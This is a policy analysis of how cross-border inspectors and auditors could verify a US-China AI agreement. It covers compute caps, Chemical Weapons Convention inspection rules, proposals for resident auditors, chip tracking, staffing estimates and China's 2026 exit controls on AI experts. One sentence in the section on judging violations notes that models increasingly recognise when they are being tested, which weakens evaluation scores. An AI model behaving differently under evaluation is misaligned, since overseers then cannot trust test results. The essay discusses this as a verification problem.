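# Whether Inspectors Could Cross Borders to Verify an International AI Agreement

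## What inspectors of AI would do and which permissions they need

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Arms control has depended on it for decades, since few governments will give up a weapon while a rival may be hiding one. Inspectors, whom an agreement entitles to enter another country and look, do much of the checking. Researchers have drafted similar agreements for artificial intelligence, some of them built around the United States and China. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the same reasoning applies to AI, because a state that limits its own AI work without knowing whether others do the same may fall behind. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), argues that governments may be unable to strike such a deal at all unless they can check it.

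### Two rules and what checking them takes

An agreement could, for example, cap the amount of computing anyone may use to train an AI model. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting it as they go, often for months on thousands of specialised chips. They measure the computing in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a possible cause of human extinction, propose such a cap in an agreement that the United States and China would lead.

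An inspector checking the cap would start by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, performs 8.6 × 10^19 in a day. Ten thousand of them running at full speed for 100 days perform 8.6 × 10^25 operations, and so do a thousand running for 1,000 days. The inspector therefore has to know how many chips there are, how long they ran, and whether they were training a new model or answering customers' queries with an existing one.

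An agreement could also require a safety test before release. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a developer must test each new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) for how far it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looks unmanageable, the developer has to fix the model and test it again before releasing it widely. Chinese commentators have asked for something similar. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, which appears on a Tsinghua University site, calls for rigorous pre-release evaluation of a model's ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge and deceive. An inspector would worry that the company had tested a tamer version than the one it sells.

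Under either rule, the verifier has to establish that a state's declarations are true and that they are complete. Baker and colleagues build their whole framework on the distinction between these two tasks. They treat whether the rule was any good as a separate problem, which no inspector can solve. A state could pass every check on a training cap and still build something dangerous if the negotiators had set the cap in the wrong place. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, accordingly starts by turning broad goals into claims that somebody can check.

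### The work that falls to people

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven rely on on-site inspectors and six on challenge inspections, which are visits at short notice to a site under suspicion. Four include human intelligence and interviews, and three would send inspectors into chip factories. The proposals are not independent, since some of the same researchers worked on more than one and most of the measures are slight variants of each other. Still, almost nobody in this literature has found a way to verify an agreement without any visits.

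Inspectors would first count chips. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Even at a known data centre, satellites cannot read the serial numbers inside, so inspectors have to enter the building and compare the machines with the declaration.

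Inspectors would also check what the chips are doing. Several proposals call for monitoring devices at data centres, such as power meters or taps on the cables between chips. Each government would suspect the other's device of spying or of having a hidden flaw, so people from both sides would need to examine it before it is installed and return to check for tampering. Inspectors would also read the logs of what the chips ran, and could rerun a piece of the declared work to see whether the result matches. The regime Koopmanschap and Barten propose starts with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, though they expect some of the technical methods to reduce that need later.

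Interviews are the oldest of these techniques. Training a large model takes many people, and Baker and colleagues note that staff who are covering something up may contradict each other. They call interviews simple and well precedented, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how well the accomplices lie.

Inspectors, auditors and evaluators do different jobs. An inspector travels under an agreement to check sites, equipment or records in a host state, the state where the inspection takes place. An auditor checks a company's records and conduct against a rule, often over weeks or months. An evaluator, who may be a person or an institute, tests what a model can do and how it behaves. Auditing already happens within national borders. The United Nations' science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the European Union, the United States and China as places where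 oversight bodies audit AI safety, and adds that companies' self-reports are no substitute for outside checks. Auditing across borders is harder, especially if the auditor is stationed inside an AI company for months, as one current proposal would have it. That auditor needs a home, a long visa and the tolerance of colleagues. An inspector needs a few days in a machine hall, and an evaluator may need only a connection to the model.

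### Six permissions, and how chemical weapons inspectors get them

Anyone who inspects AI abroad in person has to complete six steps: permission from the home state to leave, acceptance by the host state, entry, access to the site with equipment, contact with staff and records, and departure with the findings. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has the most detailed public rules for nearly all of these steps. The convention is a 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons among its 193 member states, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the inspections.

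The annex gives inspectors the least help with leaving their home countries. Its general rules bind the state that receives inspectors, and none of them obliges a government to let its own citizens go abroad to become inspectors. This gap does little harm because the inspectors are OPCW staff, normally for at most seven years, and travel on a laissez-passer, a travel document issued by the United Nations. A home government that wants to object has its best chance when the person takes the job. If an AI agreement borrowed engineers from companies or ministries for each mission, home governments would have a new chance to object before every trip.

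Host states accept or reject named inspectors through a procedure called designation. The OPCW sends each member the names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications of its inspectors. A member has 30 days to refuse any of them in writing, without giving a reason, and accepts those it does not refuse. It may also withdraw its acceptance of an inspector later, with 30 days' delay. Once the OPCW has notified a member of an inspection, however, the member cannot remove anyone from that inspection team, so it cannot use refusals to avoid a particular visit. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the Director-General can take the matter to the OPCW's Executive Council.

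Members must also give every accepted inspector a multiple-entry visa, valid for at least two years, within 30 days of receiving the list. Inspectors therefore have their visas before the OPCW picks a site. When a team arrives, the host must admit it immediately and, where necessary, help it reach the site within 12 hours. Inspectors have much of the protection that diplomats have, so the host may not arrest them, search their rooms or read their papers.

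In practice, many states do not fully comply. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that at the end of May 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, 144 of the 193 members had issued or promised two-year visas or required none. Another 29 gave visas for a year or less, and 20 had sent no usable answer. So even in a treaty that nearly every state has joined, one member in four had not fully met a clear duty to issue visas. Fifty-one members had not named the airports or border posts where a team may arrive. The OPCW warned that gaps like these could seriously slow its response in an emergency.

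In a routine inspection, inspectors have a right to unimpeded access to the site and choose what to look at. They bring equipment from a list that the members have jointly approved. The host may examine each item at the point of entry, with the inspectors present, and reject any that does not match its description or lacks its authentication papers, but it may not otherwise restrict what the team brings. An AI agreement would need a similar list, and agreeing on it could take years because the items would be computers and sensors for use next to another country's most valuable software.

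Managed access lets inspectors answer the agreed question while the host protects unrelated secrets. In a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit chemical analysis to the presence or absence of banned substances, or ask inspectors to pick a random sample of buildings. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to any violation, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. In data centres, choosing halls at random would work well, but inspectors would learn almost nothing from the doorway, because a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or running a chatbot.

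Inspectors may interview anyone who works at a facility, but a representative of the host state sits in and can object to questions as irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists on a question, the team puts it to the host in writing and can record any refusal in its report. Inspectors may also examine the documents and records they consider relevant. An AI engineer would need considerable courage to answer honestly about a secret training run in front of a government representative, which is one reason Baker and colleagues list confidential whistleblower programmes as a separate layer of verification.

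Throughout the visit, the team may communicate with headquarters in code. Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, it gives the host its preliminary findings and a list of the samples and copies it wants to take out, and the host's representative countersigns. At least two approved laboratories analyse any samples that leave the country, and the host may keep duplicates. AI companies could find the removal of copies the hardest step to accept, because a copied model file is the product itself, whereas a soil sample reveals little beyond its chemistry.

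The inspections described so far cover sites that a state has declared or agreed to open. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member may also request a challenge inspection of any suspect facility on another member's territory, declared or undeclared, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. Under Part X of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. It can then dispute the boundary of the site, but it must give access within 108 hours (four and a half days) of the landing. An AI operator could stop a training run and wipe the logs in that time, though moving ten thousand chips unseen would be much harder. Nobody from the accusing state or the accused state may serve on the team. Under the same rule in an AI agreement, neither Americans nor Chinese could inspect when one country challenged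 the other, so the two governments' travel rules for their own experts would matter far less. However, the rule would also leave fewer eligible inspectors who know how frontier AI works.

The OPCW reported in July 2025 that no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. Members with suspicions have instead requested special missions in Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere.

### Bottlenecks, and two kinds of refusal

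That record shows why a list of permissions does not reveal the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole process. A step is the bottleneck if easing it, with nothing else changed, would lead to more verification. If every OPCW member issued visas immediately, a future challenge team would travel faster, but the number of challenge inspections would still be zero because no government has been willing to request one. Money can also be the limit. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the OPCW was short of a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

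The test also separates a refused visa from a refused site, which people tend to confuse when they discuss access. If a host refuses one inspector a visa, the inspectorate can send another, and the visit goes ahead unless the host turns down so many that no competent team remains. Refusing access to a site keeps out every inspector. Under the chemical weapons rules, a state may reject an individual without giving a reason, so a rejection proves little, but a state that closes a building must still clear up the suspicion some other way. Baker and colleagues note that verifiers can presume a violation when a party will not cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Iran has at different times rejected particular UN nuclear inspectors and denied inspectors access to particular sites.

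### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

None of these rights exists for AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, which GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* cites as a sign of convergence. Officials held a first session in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

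Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month produced the most concrete result so far. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the ChinaTechNews site, prints both governments' announcements. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither mentions inspection or any other way for one side to check on the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the American fact sheet does not define an incident.

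In November, after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that both leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the nearest thing to a minimum guardrail so far, but the reported remarks include no means of checking it. Compliance would be exceptionally hard to inspect because the evidence would be inside each side's military command systems.

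The Trump administration opposes global rules on principle. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, responded to the September deal by writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. This position rules out an inspectorate like the OPCW. Two governments could still admit each other's inspectors without one, and Kratsios's words do not exclude that, though neither side has publicly proposed it.

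Many Chinese ministries and agencies have a stake in AI, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator", so a visiting team might not know who can authorize its access. The paper also predicts that the next year or two will bring technical channels between expert bodies, with political oversight above them, rather than a single arms-control treaty. If that is right, the first people to cross the border for AI verification will probably be evaluators and officials on ordinary visas, without the standing rights of chemical weapons inspectors.

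## The proposal to station foreign auditors inside AI companies

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that the United States and China each station auditors inside the other's leading AI companies, which they call whole-lab inspection. The auditors would have physical access to offices and data centres and read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing. They would see about as much as a company's head of information security does, but could not change or stop anything. Choussat and Khoja, who both work at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the proposal on the website AI Frontiers on 5 August 2026. Eight days earlier, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had urged the US government to support international tools for pacing AI development.

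Choussat and Khoja argue that governments could start monitoring a slowdown agreed with China now, using human auditors, if they were willing to expose their secrets. They are responding to a common objection that neither government would accept such exposure, and that devices able to protect the secrets cannot yet withstand a determined state. Their case depends on four claims: AI companies already keep the records auditors would need, people can recognise subtle violations, rival governments can steal the secrets anyway, and nobody can hide enough chips to run a second project elsewhere.

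### Records that the host controls

AI companies routinely log their experiments and computing jobs, and Choussat and Khoja add that most also record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. Giving an auditor access might therefore require little more than new read-only permissions. Chinese companies have already opened sensitive records to auditors from their own government. In 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*, China's internet regulator sent auditors into ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI to review training data and check that the models reflected socialist values.

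The company writes the logs and runs the servers that store them. If its government ordered it to cheat, it could keep the forbidden project on separate machines or edit the records before the auditors read them. Choussat and Khoja do not dispute that a state could fool a monitoring device, but a log file is easier to fake than a chip. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that governments should be able to prove claims about AI work instead of relying on assertions and documentation. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in this position.

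Choussat and Khoja reply that auditors would stand beside the staff, question them and examine the machines as well as check the logs. They compare hiding a training run from such auditors to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. This is persuasive for a large run, because a forger would have to keep the logs, the power consumption, the chip counts and the accounts given by dozens of engineers consistent for months.

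It is less clear whether the proposal would work against a competent state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, but cites an assessment that the highest level of audit assurance is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level combines short-notice inspections, destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. Resident auditors would provide some of the continuous monitoring, but they would still have to detect the deception.

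### Judging what counts as a violation

Choussat and Khoja want auditors to enforce rules that can't be checked by counting chips. One is a ban on autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. Auditors would identify the jobs using the most computing power and ask whether they were meant to make models more capable. They would also cap how long AI agents may work unsupervised. Another rule would limit post-training, the further training that gives a model particular skills after its main training run. Auditors would read the datasets to see which skills a company was targeting, allow training for medicine or safety, and block the rest.

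Auditors who checked the largest computing jobs first would miss a lot of research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight chips are a tiny fraction of a data centre that holds tens of thousands. Scher also notes that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more computing to test them. An auditor would probably catch a forbidden idea when the company scaled it up, some time after someone had discovered it.

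Auditors who see everything can still disagree about the rule. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this point in criticising a related plan, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a US-China deal built on openness about research. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents end up shouting at each other. The critic objects that governments sign agreements to avoid settling disputes by raw bargaining power. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited better ideas.

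Whole-lab inspection has the same gap. Choussat and Khoja suggest measuring how much a model's capability improves after post-training, but Scher warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a score can only show where to investigate further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), handles the problem better. It would have a technical body keep a list of approved training methods. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing, and the run would not start if either refused. The rule is crude, and a hostile inspector could abuse it, but everyone would know in advance what happens when the two sides disagree.

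### Whether auditors would steal trade secrets

An auditor who can read a company's code and messages can pass them to a government, which may pass them to the company's competitors. Choussat and Khoja accept this but argue that auditors would add little to the leaks that already happen. Researchers move between companies, publish their work and post breakthroughs on the company Slack. Even if companies closed those gaps, a foreign state could bribe or coerce employees, break into networks or plant spyware in the hardware supply chain. If one country pulled ahead, they argue, its methods would leak until its rival caught up.

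Scher, who does not advocate whole-lab inspection, agrees with part of this. He writes that corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state, and that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. The draft agreement bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of a training facility, but this would not stop an expert from remembering a small idea.

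Even so, an auditor with read access to everything would learn more than a spy, who gets only what one recruited employee can reach and risks arrest. The auditor would also learn how the company defends its network and which experiments failed, which saves a competitor months of wasted computing. The United States would probably lose more, since it is ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Part of that lead comes from better chips, which no auditor can take. But if theft had already given China everything useful, the lead should be smaller than it is.

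Companies have blocked inspections before to protect their trade secrets. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper suggests that an AI inspectorate of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of fear of Chinese espionage, general antagonism, and China's objections to chip export controls. An inspectorate of allies could not verify a deal between Washington and Beijing. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that no verification system removes the need for trust, because each side must still believe that the other will not use inspections to collect intelligence.

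There are two ways to limit the damage. Amodo proposes that the parties agree on a few narrow claims, for example that certain chips are only answering queries, and prove them without revealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data or customer information. The draft agreement lets inspectors see training data, but under supervision and with a log of who looked at what. But it also lets the technical body demand copies of models during and after monitored training, and another article requires that body to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, these provisions would give one country's models to the other.

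How much a leak matters depends on the agreement. Under a halt, nobody may legally use a stolen training method in a large new model, so it would mainly help a government planning to break out of the agreement. Choussat and Khoja propose a slowdown, in which companies continue permitted work and could immediately use what their government's auditors learned. Their claim that leaks hardly matter is therefore weakest for the kind of agreement they recommend.

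### Hiding chips, and closing the door

Stationing auditors inside six companies would achieve little if a seventh project ran elsewhere. To detect such a project, Choussat and Khoja propose requiring the main chip producers to hand over detailed production and sales records, comparing the total with the computing power that companies declare, and using satellite images and electricity data as a backup check.

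Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, doubts that the totals would add up. Smuggled chips may leave no sales records, governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and states may keep large numbers in military data centres that they will not open. Barnett argues that the absolute number of missing chips matters, since even a small untracked share could be enough for a dangerous training run. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how easily anyone could find a data centre with 1,000 H100s, about a tenth of the size that satellites reliably spot. On their assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, the cap in their draft, so a thousand would take about 12 days. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in 2025, took roughly three times as many operations as the cap.

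*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes monitoring chip factories with inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. Many of those inspectors would have to go to Taiwan, where TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

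In the comments on the LessWrong version of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a reader objected that a classified site would never be open to inspectors and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in an important technology. The authors' side replied that refusing inspectors would be enough to justify sabotage, even if nobody knew what the site was doing. They compared this to nuclear enrichment plants, where states respond to a ban on inspectors with pressure and sometimes by destroying the plant.

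This reply relies on force instead of verification. It also suits these two countries poorly, because both have nuclear weapons and could retaliate. Choussat and Khoja do say in the article that if either side refused or revoked access, the other could still slow it down with export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks. That may be true, but the auditors' access would then depend on each government's fear of the other.

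### Inspectors in the draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would stop the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and it uses foreign inspectors more selectively. Training above 10^24 operations would be illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24, two inspectors would have to approve each run on site. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared building that inspectors can reach, perhaps within 12 hours of an international airport. Owners would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and inspectors could watch the move.

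Inspectors are one option for monitoring the declared buildings, alongside tamper-proof cameras, monitoring devices and mechanisms on the chips themselves. If these cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors or another approved method must confirm that they stay off. Sensitive sites, such as military ones, could have more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues think human inspectors are necessary at first because owners could probably bypass today's remote technology. They estimate that chip mechanisms that could resist a capable state are two to five years away.

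The draft includes embedded auditors like those Choussat and Khoja describe only as a possibility, for "selected high-risk organizations" such as former AI companies. It also allows American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, possibly while the researcher's own government listens.

The draft's strongest tool for suspected sites is a faster version of the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. The host and the accuser would both have to approve the team, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. However, the Executive Council would have to agree to each inspection by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, which the Chemical Weapons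 Convention does not allow.

Both plans depend on a change in politics. Choussat and Khoja imagine a domestic shock that leads Washington to slow its own companies and offer China a mutual audit, which they think China would have strong reasons to accept. Others doubt that China would feel so threatened. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the current AI dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. Barnett considers states' refusal of international verification reversible, unlike progress in algorithms, which cuts the computing needed for a given capability by an estimated factor of three to 60 each year. If a government accepted inspectors later, they would have to look for much smaller clusters.

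### Which of Scher's 28 mechanisms need a foreigner on site

Scher's catalogue lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research. Eight are aimed at covert projects, 12 at declared organisations, and five at the use of declared chips, while three keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher does not sort them by who has to be present, but the descriptions roughly show which ones depend on travel.

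| What the mechanism needs | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| A foreign inspector at the site (2) | Full-time auditors in high-risk organisations; international search warrants and inspections |
| A face-to-face meeting, which could take place elsewhere (2) | Interviews; polygraphs and lie detection |
| Somebody to install or check equipment, but not to stay (9) | AI-assisted code review; employee-monitoring software; controlled work environments; monitoring of chip factories; all five checks on the use of declared chips |
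| No admitted foreign inspector (15) | Whistleblowers; two kinds of intelligence gathering; sting operations; statements by leaders; monitoring of chip design tools; staff attestations; registration of research plans; review before publication; outreach to researchers; records on request; model evaluations; the three non-proliferation measures |

Some cases could be classified differently. Inspectors might insist on visiting a company that sends them records, and a government's own technicians could install the equipment if the other side trusted the seals. Still, only two of the 28 clearly require a foreigner on the premises.

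Resident auditors and searches of suspect buildings are hard to replace. A search is the only mechanism on the list that lets a foreign official look inside a place the host wants to keep closed. For declared organisations, Scher compares resident auditors with a rule that companies keep records and hand over selected ones on request. Companies would find the record-keeping rule easier to accept, but it gives weaker evidence. Scher prefers automated checks that read code and model activity and call in a person only when something looks wrong. For covert projects, he expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to do best, and neither requires the host country to admit foreign inspectors.

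### How many auditors it would take

Suppose, for illustration, that each side wants to watch 20 of the other's data centres around the clock, with two posts in each, and to place ten daytime auditors in each of six companies.

- A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week. At 35 hours a person, that is 4.8 people.
- Twenty data centres with two posts each make 40 posts, which need 192 people.
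- Six companies with ten auditors each need 60 people.
- The total is 252. If the host rejects 30 percent of nominees, the sending side has to nominate 252 ÷ 0.7 = 360.

The calculation leaves out holidays. If each person spends six weeks a year away from post, the 252 people needed become about 285 and the 360 nominees become about 407. If the host rejects half of the nominees instead of 30 percent, the sending side needs 504 names even without holidays. The number of sites affects the total more than holidays or rejections do. A hundred data centres would need 960 people for the posts alone. The draft agreement's 16-chip threshold could cover far more sites than that unless governments moved the chips into fewer buildings, which the draft allows the technical body to require.

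Finding enough experts could be difficult. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff worldwide. They added up the contributors named in six papers and announcements, which came to 2,708, and rounded up to account for companies that do not publish such lists. The 360 nominees would be 7 percent of the 5,000, but each country would have to nominate its own people. The three Chinese papers in the count, from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, name 544 contributors, and 360 nominees would be two thirds of that number. The true share would be much lower because China has many more AI engineers than those three teams, but the comparison shows that a few hundred nominees could be a significant part of the group with direct experience of frontier models.

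About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and losing 360 of them would make little difference. But David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust only "sub-150" people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. No inspectorate could recruit from that group. None of these estimates accounts for security clearances, which governments would surely demand of anyone reading a rival's secrets. The number of people who have both the skill and the clearance, and whose employers would let them go, could be much smaller than 5,000. China would also have to let its experts leave.

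A clearance does not solve the conflict of interest either. An engineer who spends a year reading a competitor's code could take its trade secrets back to their old job. A halt would ease the shortage of inspectors, since it would put many frontier researchers out of work and some of them could take these jobs. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, as a model for supporting displaced researchers. Under a slowdown, companies would still be competing to hire frontier researchers.

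Most of the 252 would not need to be frontier researchers. The 192 people at the data centres would check seals, meters and chip counts, which a trained technician can do. The 60 in the companies would have to tell forbidden research from permitted research. If 30 percent of nominees were rejected, the sending side would have to find about 86 experts to fill those 60 posts, perhaps fewer if AI agents did much of the reading. Round-the-clock posts account for most of the demand, and governments may not need them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant. With two people per data centre and devices monitoring the rest of the time, the 20 sites would need 40 people instead of 192, and the sending side would have to nominate about 143 people to fill those and the 60 company posts.

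## China's exit and entry controls on AI experts

An agreement can only use inspectors whose governments let them leave home, and China now decides case by case whether its leading AI researchers may go abroad. It does this through exit controls, which determine who may leave a country, while entry controls, such as visas and entry bans, determine which foreigners may come in. China tightened both between early 2025 and September 2026. Advice not to travel, a duty to ask permission and a legal ban on leaving would each affect an inspector differently, though news coverage tends to group them together as "travel curbs".

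### Advice, passports and permission

China's controls on AI experts' travel began as advice. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province had warned AI entrepreneurs and researchers against travelling to the United States. There was no official ban, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal how far Chinese technology had advanced, or that the United States would detain them as leverage in negotiations. Travel remained legal, but few founders would want to annoy a government with so much power over their business.

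At about the same time, staff at DeepSeek began handing in their passports. The company had recently released R1, which made American competitors rethink how much computing a frontier model needs. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports the usual justification, that the work might expose staff to state or commercial secrets. Employers sometimes present the practice as company policy and sometimes as government guidance.

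This is not legally an exit ban, although The Next Web calls it "an exit ban applied informally and without judicial review". Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explain that a public body's decision to hold its officials' passports is an internal matter. Border officers can enforce a ban only after a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified them. The same distinction should hold for private companies, although the practical effect on an engineer whose employer holds their passport may be much the same.

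*China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that by May 2026, people in advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad if government agencies considered them strategically important. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) notes that China had held the passports of academics, public employees and state-company executives for years, but had not extended such controls this far into private AI companies. The restrictions cover founders, researchers and executives, though Nusca could not establish whether seniority or role determines who is restricted.

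On 28 September Bloomberg reported that China had extended the restrictions to families. According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives must now get approval even for short trips, and Beijing plans to add more people over time. Asia Times (2026) describes earlier pilot schemes in the rare-earth industry that required relatives of core staff to apply well in advance to travel, and barred the staff from joining similar foreign companies for three years after leaving their jobs.

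Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources both times, so the evidence for the approval requirement is weaker than the evidence for the published law described below. The size of the list is also uncertain. The Next Web describes a group growing from a handful of DeepSeek staff to several thousand researchers.

### The Manus case

The government had already banned some people outright from leaving the country. Manus, a company that makes AI agents, started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore, but the move did not put the company or its founders out of Beijing's reach. After Meta bought Manus for $2 billion, the Chinese authorities barred its chief executive from leaving the country in March 2026, according to press reports cited in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026) by CISTEC, a Japanese export-control centre. Nusca reports that the ban covered the co-founders. In April the government ordered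 Meta to unwind the purchase.

The new exit rules did not exist yet, so any legal basis for the ban must have come from older powers. Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, already allowed exit bans to protect national security and interests. CISTEC believes the new rules give bans like the one on Manus a clear legal basis.

### The September 2026 provisions, article by article

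Premier Li Qiang signed the new rules, which the government published on 31 July, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). They took effect on 15 September. The rules have 19 articles and apply to anyone crossing the Chinese border, whatever their profession. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) prints the first seven, including those that matter for inspectors, in Chinese and English.

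The purpose stated in Article 1 is to protect both travellers' rights and national security. Article 2 requires officials to publish alerts about dangerous countries and, when necessary, dissuade people from visiting the riskiest ones. It does not empower them to stop anyone, but a Chinese warning can have a large effect. After Japan's prime minister made remarks about Taiwan in November 2025, Beijing advised citizens to avoid Japan. Between January and June 2026, according to Asia Times, Japan received roughly 2.06 million tourists from mainland China, a drop of 56.4 percent from the same months of 2025.

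Under Article 3, travellers must give true reasons for their trips, and officials may demand documents and electronic data to check those reasons. Anyone who writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy. If a traveller lies, officials can refuse travel documents or the trip.

Article 4 sets out three grounds for banning a Chinese citizen from leaving.

| What the citizen did | Who decides | How long the ban lasts |
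|---|---|---|
| Served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Broke the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the provincial government once diplomats or others have verified the facts | Six months to three years from the return to China |
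| Violated export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No stated limit |

The technology ground matters most for AI engineers. In *China's new exit and entry regulation*, Zhou (2026) notes that the regulation sets no time limit. The words "may endanger" also let officials act early, and a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times reads them as permission to step in before any harm occurs.

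A professor at China People's Police University read the rules more narrowly in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026). The professor said the authorities must show both a violation and a possible danger, so ordinary business trips and academic exchanges are safe. Song and Guan agree that someone's occupation or employer is not enough to restrict their travel. The text of the rules supports them, since it requires a violation.

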